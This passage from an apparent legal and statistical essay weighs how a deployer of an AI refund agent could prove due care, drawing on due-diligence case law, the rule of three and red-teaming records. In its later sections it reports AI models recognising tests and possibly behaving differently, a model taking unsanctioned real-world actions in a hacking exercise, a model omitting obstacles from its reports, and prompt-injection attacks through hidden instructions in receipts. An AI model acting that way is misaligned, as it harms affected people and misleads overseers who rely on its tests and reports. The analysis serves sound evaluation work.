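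One manufacturer did succeed with spot checks. In *Bibby-Cheshire v Golden Wonder* (1972), the company had sold underweight bags of chips. It used the best filling machines available, though no machine could guarantee that every bag was full. It could not afford to weigh 20 million bags a week, but its random checks were good enough to catch any machine that consistently underfilled. The court accepted this defense. The decision is encouraging for deployers because it shows that a business can be excused for an occasional failure it could not have eliminated, if its checks would have revealed a persistent one.

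Courts were much less willing to excuse defendants who skipped a simple, obvious check. A jeweler lost the defense in 1970 over a "waterproof" watch that filled with water, because it had relied on its wholesaler's reputation and nobody had tried putting one in a glass of water. In *Riley v Webb* (1987), a wholesaler's order forms required goods to meet "any relevant statutory requirements", but the wholesaler still lost because it could have obtained a specific assurance about the goods or named the regulations in the contract.

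The Consumer Protection Act 1987 includes a similar rule on suppliers. A defendant who relied on someone else's information must show that this was reasonable, given the steps it took or could have taken to verify the information and any reason it had to disbelieve it. *Kenworthy v The Council for the Borough of North Tyneside* (2007), a High Court case about a painted toy with too much lead and chromium, sets out the provision. The supplier's UK agent had relied on the supplier's contractual guarantee. He asked for safety information only when someone else wanted to see it, although the technical files were free on request. The magistrates thought he should have checked without being prompted. The High Court quashed his conviction on another ground without deciding this point, so the case does not settle how strict the rule is.

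### Canada and the problem of hindsight

The defendant in *Sault Ste. Marie* was the Ontario city of that name, which had hired a contractor, Cherokee, to dispose of its garbage. Cherokee chose a site beside a creek, covered the springs there and piled garbage to within twenty feet of the water. After a court convicted Cherokee of pollution, prosecutors charged the city, which had taken no part in the dumping.

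In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada divided offenses into three classes. For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind. For offenses of "absolute liability", proof of the forbidden act is enough, and care is no excuse. Most regulatory offenses fall between these, and the court called them offenses of "strict liability". Despite the name, negligence is only presumed, and the defendant can rebut the presumption by showing due care. The prosecution must prove the act beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant must then prove on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that it took all reasonable care. Handing the work to Cherokee did not settle the city's guilt either way. The city had not brought evidence directed to the due-care defense, so the court ordered a new trial.

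*The Decline and Fall of the Due Diligence Defence* (Keen, Manhas and Bouhid, 2024) describes two branches of the defense. A defendant can show either that it did not know of the hazard and could not reasonably have known, or that it took reasonable care to avoid the harm. The first branch will rarely help a deployer when the risk is well known, as prompt injection is. It might help when the risk is a fault in a particular model that the developer had kept secret.

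In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld this burden in *Wholesale Travel*, a case about misleading advertising. The defendant argued that having to prove its own care violated the presumption of innocence. The court replied that regulators could hardly enforce such offenses if they had to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt, and that the defendant had chosen to enter a regulated business. Both reasons apply fairly well to a company that chooses to deploy an agent and keeps the agent's logs.

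Keen and his co-authors think that Canadian courts have since made the defense too hard to win. They complain that judges look back from the accident, work out what would have prevented it, and treat its absence as a lack of care. They argue that if the offense itself proves that the defense must fail, the defense no longer exists. All three are lawyers who work for companies, and they wrote for an energy industry seminar, so their view is unsurprising. But the danger is real for AI agents, because after any accident someone can describe the one test that would have caught the problem. The word "all" makes this danger worse. According to Business Companion's *Product safety*, guidance from Britain's Chartered Trading Standards Institute, a defendant fails if there was even one reasonable step that it could have taken and did not.

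A deployer's best protection against being judged in hindsight is probably a record, made before the accident, of which precautions it considered and why it rejected some. A judge can use the record to compare a rejected precaution's cost with its expected benefit as they looked at the time, though the record cannot make a bad decision reasonable.

### Employers in Germany and Switzerland

The German and Swiss codes apply a similar structure to claims for damages, so they are closer to a suit against a deployer. Section 831 of the German Civil Code (BGB) makes an employer liable for harm that a person working under its direction unlawfully causes in the course of a task. The employer escapes liability if it proves that it took proper care in selecting the person and, where the job required it, in supplying equipment and directing the work. It also escapes liability if it proves that the harm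 would have happened even with proper care, an argument that did not help Boots.

German courts have read a continuing duty into the word "selection". An employer must keep checking that a worker is fit for the job, and must check more closely if the job is dangerous, such as driving. The courts have also allowed large businesses to prove only that they chose and supervised the senior employee between them and the worker, much as Tesco did. But they undid much of that concession by holding businesses liable for their own poor organization. A company that has no one responsible for supervising a risky task cannot escape liability by showing that it hired good people.

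Article 55 of the Swiss Code of Obligations requires the employer to prove that it took all the care the circumstances demanded to prevent harm of that kind, or that the harm would have occurred even with such care. Swiss courts are strict in examining how the employer selected, instructed and supervised its people, and how it organized the work. In a 1984 decision of the Federal Supreme Court (BGE 110 II 456), a worker was hurt when a lifting loop came out of a concrete manhole frame. The court held that the manufacturer should have inspected its finished products if that could prevent injuries. If inspection was impossible or too burdensome, the manufacturer should have chosen a design that almost entirely ruled out the fault and the danger.

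Few older decisions are as relevant to untestable agents as the Swiss court's. Under its reasoning, a business that cannot check everything still owes the same care and must put it into the design. The marketplace cannot test every refund request, but it can build the payment system so that no refund exceeds the price of the order, whatever the agent decides. Both codes were written for human helpers, however, so a court would have to extend them by analogy to cover an AI agent.

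### Failure to prevent bribery and fraud

Britain's Bribery Act 2010 made it an offense for a business to fail to prevent bribery by people who perform services for it. The business has a complete defense if it proves that it had "adequate procedures." The Ministry of Justice's official guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, concedes that no procedures can detect and prevent all bribery, and recommends putting effort where the risk is greatest.

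The guidance sets out six principles: proportionate procedures, commitment by top management, risk assessment, due diligence on the people the business deals with, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. The first principle, as the law firm Willkie quotes it, requires procedures to fit the organization's risks and the nature, scale and complexity of its activities, and to be "effectively implemented and enforced".

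In the 2018 *Skansen* case, a jury rejected the defense and convicted the company. Skansen Interiors was a refurbishment company with about 30 employees. Its managing director had paid £10,000 in bribes to win contracts, and a further payment was stopped when a new chief executive became suspicious. The company investigated, adopted an anti-bribery policy and reported itself to the authorities. At trial it argued that a small business did not need elaborate procedures. It had general policies on honesty, contracts that prohibited bribery, and financial controls that had blocked the last payment. But it had no specific bribery policy at the time, and little evidence that it had told employees about the act. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say which gap mattered most, and the verdict is not a precedent. The case does show that investigating and reporting bribery may not make up for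 having had weak procedures to prevent it.

Other companies have mostly settled. The law firm CMS (2023) notes that recent cases ended in deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend a case on agreed conditions. According to CMS, these agreements have limited value as precedents, and even sophisticated controls have sometimes been judged inadequate because a gap in them let the bribery happen. Such judgments are hard to reconcile with the guidance's statement that no procedures are perfect, unless a reasonable business would have found the gap.

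Since September 1, 2025, large organizations have faced a similar offense of failing to prevent fraud, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. It applies when an employee or other associated person commits fraud to benefit the organization or its clients. The defense is that the organization had prevention procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was not reasonable to expect any. The Home Office's guidance uses nearly the same six principles and warns that a business will rarely be able to justify having done no risk assessment. It recommends that a business that decides not to guard against a particular risk record the decision and the name and position of whoever authorized it. Deployers of AI agents could adopt that practice now. An AI agent cannot commit fraud, so these offenses matter here mainly as a model for a due-care defense.

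### Four recurring demands

The statutes differ in their wording, but courts and regulators have asked for much the same things under all of them. For the refund agent, they come to this:

- A system fitted to the particular risk. The marketplace should have a written list of the ways in which this agent could cost sellers money, such as forged receipts, hidden instructions and duplicate payments, with a precaution against each or a reason for having none. A general policy on responsible AI would be about as useful as Skansen's policies on honesty.
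- Proof that people operated the system. If an employee has to approve unusual refunds, the records should show when each approval happened, what the employee saw and how many requests he or she refused. An employee who approved 400 refunds in an hour has done little more than Clement did.
- Checks in proportion to the danger. City of Nottingham Trading Standards' *Ensuring compliance with Trading Standards law* (2011) advises businesses to set the size of a sample by the seriousness of a failure, the volume and complexity of the product, earlier results and the cost of testing, among other things. An agent that can pay out $2,000 at a time needs more checking than one capped at $200.
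- A response to warnings. Nottingham's guidance also asks businesses to keep track of complaints and use them to put things right. If sellers reported unexplained refunds in March and the marketplace changed nothing, its tests from January would be a weak answer to a loss in April.

### How far the analogy holds

Crayons from one batch resemble each other far more than an agent's actions do, because they share a recipe and a production line. One poisonous packet therefore suggests that many others are poisonous, and a good random sample describes the rest fairly well. The refund agent meets a new message each time, and some of its customers are looking for one that will fool it. Knowing how the agent was tested could help them, whereas knowing how an importer tests crayons does not make the crayons more toxic. The sampling cases therefore give only a minimum for agents. If one packet was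 too few for a uniform batch, a handful of tests cannot be enough for an agent, and even a sample that would satisfy a court for crayons may be inadequate.

The comparison works better for some failures. The same model handles all 200,000 tasks a month, so if it misreads one receipt of a certain type, it will probably misread many more like it. Such an error resembles a faulty filling machine at Golden Wonder, and regular spot checks should find it. However, the marketplace often couldn't use Golden Wonder's excuse about cost. Weighing 20 million bags a week was too expensive, but a computer can compare every refund with the price of the order for almost nothing.

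Another difference between employees and agents is that an agent's explanation of its action may not accurately describe what led to it. The manager in Northwich could be asked why he had not checked the shelf, and it turned out that he had thought four empty cases were full. An employee who ignores clear orders can also lose a job or face prosecution. In *Westminster City Council v Turner Gow* (1984), also in Oxfordshire's summaries, a coal merchant escaped conviction for a short delivery because it had given its drivers written instructions and checked loads at the weighbridge, and the driver had deliberately disobeyed. A deployer should expect less credit for written instructions alone, because they do not deter an agent as they deter a driver, and developers and deployers know that agents sometimes disregard them.

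A deployer can record far more of an agent's work than Tesco could of its store manager's, including each message the agent read, each tool it used and each payment it made. A court that cannot question the agent has good reason to expect those records, and to be suspicious of a deployer that could have kept them cheaply but did not.

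## What a clean test record can and cannot prove

A short calculation shows how little Raysun's one clean packet of crayons proved, and it also applies to the marketplace's 10,000 clean tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the refund agent commits a harmful act on a fraction p of its tasks, and that each test is an independent random draw from the tasks it will meet in service. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

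(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When n is above about 30, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 3 gives this approximation its name, the "rule of three".

For Raysun's single packet, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, because a consignment in which 19 packets out of 20 were poisonous would still have passed one time in 20. Even if all 18 of the toys that P&M Supplies tested were sound, about 15% of the batch, or 12,000 toys, could have been defective. The marketplace's 10,000 clean tests give a far lower bound of 3 in 10,000, but at 200,000 tasks a month that still means up to 60 harmful acts a month.

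The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a prediction of it. The true rate may be zero or 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 clean tests are too few to distinguish the two. They do rule out frequent failures. An agent that went wrong on one refund in 1,000 would have only about one chance in 22,000 of passing all 10,000 tests.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate left open | Harmful acts a month | Monthly loss at $2,000 each | Monthly loss with the $200 cap |
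| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 600 | $1,200,000 | $120,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 60 | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 6 | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.2 | $400 | $40 |

The refund cap lowers the worst-case loss by as much as running ten times as many tests would.

No rule of law requires 95% confidence. A civil court normally asks what is more probable than not, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a method that comes closer to that question. It starts from what an observer believed before the tests and updates that belief with the results. For an observer who began with no idea of the failure rate, the probability of getting through t more hours without a failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

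t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we count tasks instead of hours, the marketplace has an even chance of getting through its next 10,000 refunds, about a day and a half of work, without a harmful act. Its chance of a clean month is 10,000/210,000, or just under 5%. On the same assumptions, the agent is as likely as not to average 14 or more harmful acts a month. A judge might reasonably find the figure of 14 more useful than 60.

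A deployer can cite the quality of the model it bought and the good behavior of its earlier agents as grounds for confidence before testing, but Littlewood and Strigini show that such evidence usually counts for less than people expect. If a way of building software has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four well-behaved agents would therefore leave a one-in-six chance that the fifth misbehaves, even if all five were alike. Stronger beliefs need their own evidence. In one of their examples, an observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours only if the observer more or less believed it already.

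### Aircraft, cars and refunds

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Airliner manufacturers had to meet a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this requirement is not absurd, since it still implies about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But nobody can show by testing that a system meets it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years.

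Fixing faults as they turn up does not make the method work. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the program's average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. They estimated that it would have needed 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last fault alone would have taken some 340,000 years.

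Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

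Testing is easier for the marketplace. It can accept a much higher failure rate because a wrong refund won't kill anyone, and it can simulate many refunds at once. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can be feasible for a system that receives few inputs and takes little time to test. They estimate that it would take 16 days with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test. The marketplace might therefore be able to simulate three million refunds. But someone also has to determine whether the agent handled each one correctly, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than running the test.

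The car study also suggests basing the number of tests on the performance of the people the system replaces. Suppose the marketplace's clerks made a harmful mistake on one refund in 5,000. To show that the agent is no worse, the marketplace would need 15,000 clean tests, so 10,000 would be too few. The clerks' record would not determine what care requires, because a better precaution might be cheap, but the marketplace could use it to explain why it stopped testing when it did.

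A rate also helps a company decide which other precautions are worth their cost. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that such figures matter for showing that a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a British safety principle that resembles Hand's formula. He accepts that engineers cannot always produce them, but warns that where they can, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

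### What breaks the calculation

Every figure so far assumes that the tests were random draws from the agent's real work. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of predicting a program's reliability in service from its test results, and they warn that results from one environment cannot currently predict reliability in another. If the marketplace took its tests at random from last month's refund requests, it roughly meets the condition, and even odd requests had their fair chance of inclusion. If its staff made up the tests, some kinds of live task will be missing. Let s be the share of live tasks that are unlike anything tested. The clean record puts no limit on how often the agent fails on those, so in the worst case it fails on all of them, and the bound becomes

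(1 − s) × 3/n + s

With s = 1%, this comes to about 1.03%, or roughly 2,060 harmful acts a month, about 2,000 of them from the untested 1%. Nobody should expect an agent to fail on every unfamiliar task, but if it failed on only a tenth of them, the total would still be about 260, more than four times the original bound. More tests of the familiar kinds would hardly help, since even a million of them would leave the worst case at about 2,000.

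The marketplace can estimate s with fairly little work by drawing 300 live requests at random and checking whether each resembles something it has tested. If all 300 do, the rule of three puts s below 1% with about 95% confidence. Someone has to judge what counts as a resemblance, though, and a language model may handle two requests differently even when they look alike to a person.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 400 situations, each worded in 25 ways. If the agent treats all the wordings of a situation alike, the marketplace has in effect run only 400 tests, and the bound rises to 3/400, or 1,500 harmful acts a month. If the wording makes some difference, the bound is between 60 and 1,500. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely results within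 a group agree. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces the 10,000 tests to the equivalent of about 2,900 and raises the bound to about 200 harmful acts a month. Live failures can be correlated too, so an average of 60 a month may mean many quiet months and then several hundred identical errors in a week.

Earlier tests may not apply after an update. If the developer replaced the model after the first 9,000 tests, only 1,000 were run on the agent now in service, and the bound is 600 harmful acts a month. If the developer replaces it on the 21st of a 30-day month and nobody retests, the untested share s for that month is a third. The older tests may still be useful evidence if the change was small, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They make the same point about repairs, since a fix can introduce a new fault. They see no way to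 become confident that it hasn't except a long run without a failure caused by the fix. A deployer that found three failures, fixed them and then reports "10,000 clean tests" should therefore count only the tests run since the last fix.

A test record that gives only a model's name does not show which variant the testers used, and variants can behave very differently. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers several variants of the OpenAI model that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguard settings. With some of the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. A newer model is also not always better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's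 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. A refund agent with that habit might approve a claim without mentioning that it could not open the receipt.

The calculation doesn't hold for fraudsters, because they choose their requests. If the agent fails on one ordinary request in 3,333, a fraudster who can send 10,000 varied requests has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then send it again. If fraudsters send 0.2% of all requests and nobody has tested their methods, the coverage formula gives a rough worst case of about 460 harmful acts a month. The worst case would be higher if their share grew, as it probably would once word spread that a method worked. Only adversarial tests, in which people try to make the agent fail, provide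 evidence of how well it resists fraudsters.

Finally, the testers may have missed some failures. If their checks catch only a fraction d of the harmful acts, the bound is 3/(d × n), so checks that miss half of them double the bound to 120 a month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated monitor to count models' attempts to cheat in its evaluations. It refined the monitor several times and compared its output with cheating that people had identified, but still presents the counts as lower bounds. A marketplace that has one language model grade another should be especially careful, because a forged receipt that fools the agent may well fool the grader. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for all of them.

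### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Some researchers have tried to learn more from small test sets by measuring how close the model came to failing. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a harmful answer it never gave may still have had a measurable probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates this probability for each test query, then uses the pattern among the highest values to forecast how high they would go in a larger set.

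They tried this with harmful outputs concerning 19 substances, drawing 1,000 random test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries for each. A complete harmful answer is very improbable, so they instead measured the probability of keywords that would signal one. They could forecast how often queries in deployment would pass a given danger level even when no query in the test set had passed it. The forecasts depended heavily on how the extreme values were assumed to be distributed. A method that assumed a log-normal distribution moderately underestimated those values and therefore severely underestimated how often the behavior would occur. Two experts in court could thus derive very different rates from the same test results.

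*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose estimated risk is no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n future queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The researchers wrote each of 309 queries in 25 ways and used 30% of the 7,725 versions to forecast the risk on the rest. The forecasts were reliable at several levels of harmfulness. But the unseen queries came from the same pool as the tested ones, and there were only a little more than twice as many, whereas the refund agent gets 20 times as many tasks every month as the marketplace ever tested.

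These methods are promising for rare failures on familiar kinds of task. They do not address the untested share s, and they may be hard to apply to an agent, whose harmful act can depend on a long chain of steps. Tests built from real work would improve coverage. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to forecast misaligned behavior by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. A marketplace could similarly replay old refund requests with the payments switched off.

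### Agents that recognize tests

A test is poor evidence of an agent's live behavior if the agent can recognize the test and acts differently during it. *‘I think you're testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests and told the researchers so. Among the models of late 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

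OpenAI's models show the same trend. According to Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. Mowshowitz relates that OpenAI then reported more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A model can consider whether a task is a test without behaving better because of it. Some evidence suggests that this awareness affects behavior, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In its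 *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

A dispute over an accident in July 2026 shows how hard a good test result can be to interpret. UK AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better when the investigators tested them. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. If they cannot agree on what a good result means, a marketplace that bought the model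 will not be able to settle the question.

Bad results are easier to interpret than clean ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A deployer should therefore not dismiss a harmful act in testing by saying the agent "knew it wasn't real".

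The rule of three can give a rough worst case for clean results. Suppose the refund agent recognized 96% of its tests, and that good behavior in a recognized test is no evidence. Only 400 of the 10,000 tests would then count, and up to 1,500 harmful acts a month would remain possible. This is surely too pessimistic for most failures, since an agent that misreads a blurred receipt will probably misread it in a test too. Discounting recognized tests makes more sense for misconduct, such as getting around a limit on permissions, because an agent seems most likely to behave differently under test there. The agent might also recognize fewer of the marketplace's tests than UK AISI's 96%, because a replayed refund request probably looks much more like ordinary work than a hacking exercise does.

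Developers have begun to attach similar warnings to their own results. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to the GPT-6 Astra system card, warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A deployer that offers the card as evidence of care should expect the other side to cite the note.

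### What a deployer should state about its tests

"We ran 10,000 tests and nothing went wrong" leaves out almost everything a judge would need. A useful statement covers five things:

- The number of tests since the last change or fix, and how many distinct situations they contained. It should also mention any failures that the deployer found and repaired along the way.
- Where the tests came from. A random sample of real requests is worth more than the same number of requests that staff invented or the developer supplied.
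- How closely they resembled live use, including the estimated share of live tasks unlike any test, and whether the agent's reasoning showed that it suspected a test.
- The exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its safeguard settings, with dates.
- The failure rate that the tests rule out, how confident the deployer is of it, and what it means in harmful acts and money per month.

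For the marketplace, such a statement might read: "In the first week of May, we replayed 10,000 randomly chosen refund requests from April on the version now in service. Automatic checks and a manual review of 500 cases found no harmful acts. We are 95% confident that requests like April's will lead to at most about 60 harmful acts a month. We have not measured how the agent handles new kinds of fraud."

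A deployer that worked out this figure before the accident can show what it did in response, such as adding the refund cap. Its lawyers may dislike the calculation because a claimant can cite the 60 as proof that the company expected to harm people, but the claimant's expert can do the same division in a minute.

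## How to judge a red-teaming record

The marketplace admitted at the end of its statement about its tests that nobody had measured how the refund agent handles new kinds of fraud. The usual way to find out is red-teaming, in which people try to make the agent misbehave before someone malicious does. Ordinary tests show how the agent handles typical work, whereas red-teamers look for the worst thing they can get it to do. If an attempt fails, they learn from it and try something else, as a fraudster would.

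One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If a red-teamer persuades the agent to refund $2,000 for an order that never existed, the marketplace knows that this can happen and roughly how much effort it took. Finding nothing proves much less, because red-teamers choose their attempts and the rule of three works only for random draws from the agent's real work. Ten thousand failed attacks may all be variations on the same bad idea. Nobody can therefore convert "our red team found nothing" into a failure rate, so a judge has to look at how well the red team searched.

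The marketplace could check the search by planting known weaknesses in a test copy of the agent and counting how many the red team finds. It could also have two teams work separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which suggests 20 weaknesses. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones. If the lists had only one weakness in common, the same calculation would give a total of 120, of which the teams would have found only 21.

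### How often agents fail under attack

Skilled attackers have nearly always found a vulnerability, so a judge should be a little suspicious of a red team that found none. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes what was then the largest public competition of its kind, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from UK AISI and several developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Of their about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded. Attackers repeatedly got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behavior the organizers chose.

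That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The researchers also report an average of 12.7%, but that is the rate per user session, which could include several attempts. Lawyers on either side could easily quote the wrong figure. Neither is a failure rate for the refund agent, which has different tools and faces different attackers. But if fraudsters sent 400 of its 200,000 monthly requests and succeeded as often per attempt as the competitors, about 14 attacks a month would succeed. They would cost sellers $28,000, or $2,800 with the refund cap.

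Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, compared with 5.7% when they wrote to it directly. For forbidden actions, as opposed to leaks or forbidden text, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The refund agent reads receipts from strangers all day, so a red team that only typed messages into the chat window would have missed the more dangerous route.

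The researchers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke nearly all of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. An attack that worked on one model often worked on others, especially models from the same developer. A fraudster may therefore use a method that someone else developed on a different company's agent. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool, so buying the best model available is no substitute for attacking the finished agent.

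Layers of defense seem to help. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes a ten-day contest with 217 active players and 11 challenges, held by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box in September 2025. About 98% of the players solved the introductory challenge, but defenses with several steps slowed many of them, and only about 34% solved the last one. Some of the others may have run out of time. Still, a third of the players solved it within ten days, and a marketplace can lose a lot of money to one fraudster.

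These contests are more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the figures do not show how often agents fail as of December 2026. A deployer that believes its newer model has solved the problem should be able to show results from its own agent.

### What a credible record contains

The record should begin with the marketplace's written list of the ways the agent could cost sellers money. Fraudulent customers are the obvious threat, but a seller might also want to drain a competitor's balance. For each threat, the record should show attacks that test it or explain why it was not tested. The marketplace should write the list before the attacks begin, because a list written afterwards tends to match whatever the team happened to try.

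The red team should attack the agent that customers will use, with the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filters. The payment tool can move pretend money as long as it follows the real rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. That software can make an agent more dangerous, since a model that behaves well in conversation may act on a forged receipt once it can read attachments. It can also limit the harm from a model that is easily fooled, for example by rejecting any refund larger than the order. The record should list every difference between the test copy and the live agent.

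A judge also needs to know who the attackers were, how long they had and what they could see. If the people who built the agent fail to break it in ten hours, that is weak evidence that it is safe, because they probably overlooked the same problems when attacking it as when building it. Two outsiders' failure to break it in two weeks is much better evidence, if they have broken similar agents. It is reasonable to show the outsiders the agent's instructions and code, which a fraudster would not have, because fraudsters have months to experiment and the extra access partly makes up for the red team's shorter time.

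The results should include every successful attack, with the harm it would have caused and the number of attempts it took. They should also include failed attacks, which show where the team looked, and near misses. If the agent agreed to pay $5,000 and only the cap stopped the payment, the marketplace needs to know both that the agent failed and that the cap worked. Fraudsters could use a complete record as a manual, so the marketplace has good reason to restrict who reads it. A court can still read the details in private.

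For each successful attack, the record should show what the marketplace changed and when. Adding "do not obey instructions in receipts" to the agent's instructions is a weak fix because the next attacker will use other words. A limit in the payment system is much stronger. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. That seems sensible as long as the court asks whether the architecture stops the attacks the red team found.

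Retests need enough repetitions because an attack that fails on one run may succeed on the next. Suppose an attack worked on 6% of tries before the fix. If the fix did nothing, the chance that ten more tries would all fail is 0.94^10, or about 54%, while the chance that fifty would all fail is only about 5%. This calculation is valid, unlike a failure rate for the whole red-teaming exercise, because the team is repeating one attack under the same conditions. The team should then try variations of the attack, preferably without help from whoever wrote the fix.

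Finally, the record should list the weaknesses that the marketplace decided not to fix, with the reasons and the name of the person who accepted the risk. A record that explains why some weaknesses remain is better evidence of care than one that lists no remaining weaknesses. Suppose the only sure way to stop hidden instructions is to have employees read every receipt, at $50,000 a month. On the rough estimate above, successful attacks cost sellers $28,000 a month, so under Hand's formula the marketplace may reasonably reject the manual check. But rejecting a refund cap that removes nine-tenths of the loss and costs almost nothing would be unreasonable.

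Red-teaming can also be a paper exercise, and the record usually gives it away:

| Part of the record | Sign of a paper exercise |
| --- | --- |
| Threats | A general list that would suit any chatbot and does not mention refunds |
| Configuration | The team attacked the bare model, or a demonstration version with no payment tool |
| Attackers | No names, hours or number of attempts |
| Results | A pass mark, or a summary with no transcripts behind it |
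| Fixes | New wording that blocks one attack and nothing similar |
| Retests | One successful retry, or none after the model changed |
| Unfixed weaknesses | None, or "risk accepted" without a reason or a name |
| Timing | The report arrived after the company had announced the launch date |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations of AI developers may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. The same is true of a deployer's red team. If its findings never led the deployer to delay a release, remove a tool or lower a limit, the deployer should be able to explain why nothing needed changing.

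### Independent red-teamers

Employees can attack an agent competently, but their employer wants to launch it. Outside testers are more convincing if they can choose what to examine and report what they find. In late 2026 the largest developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies, and the terms of that access show how much independence even a well-known evaluator can get.

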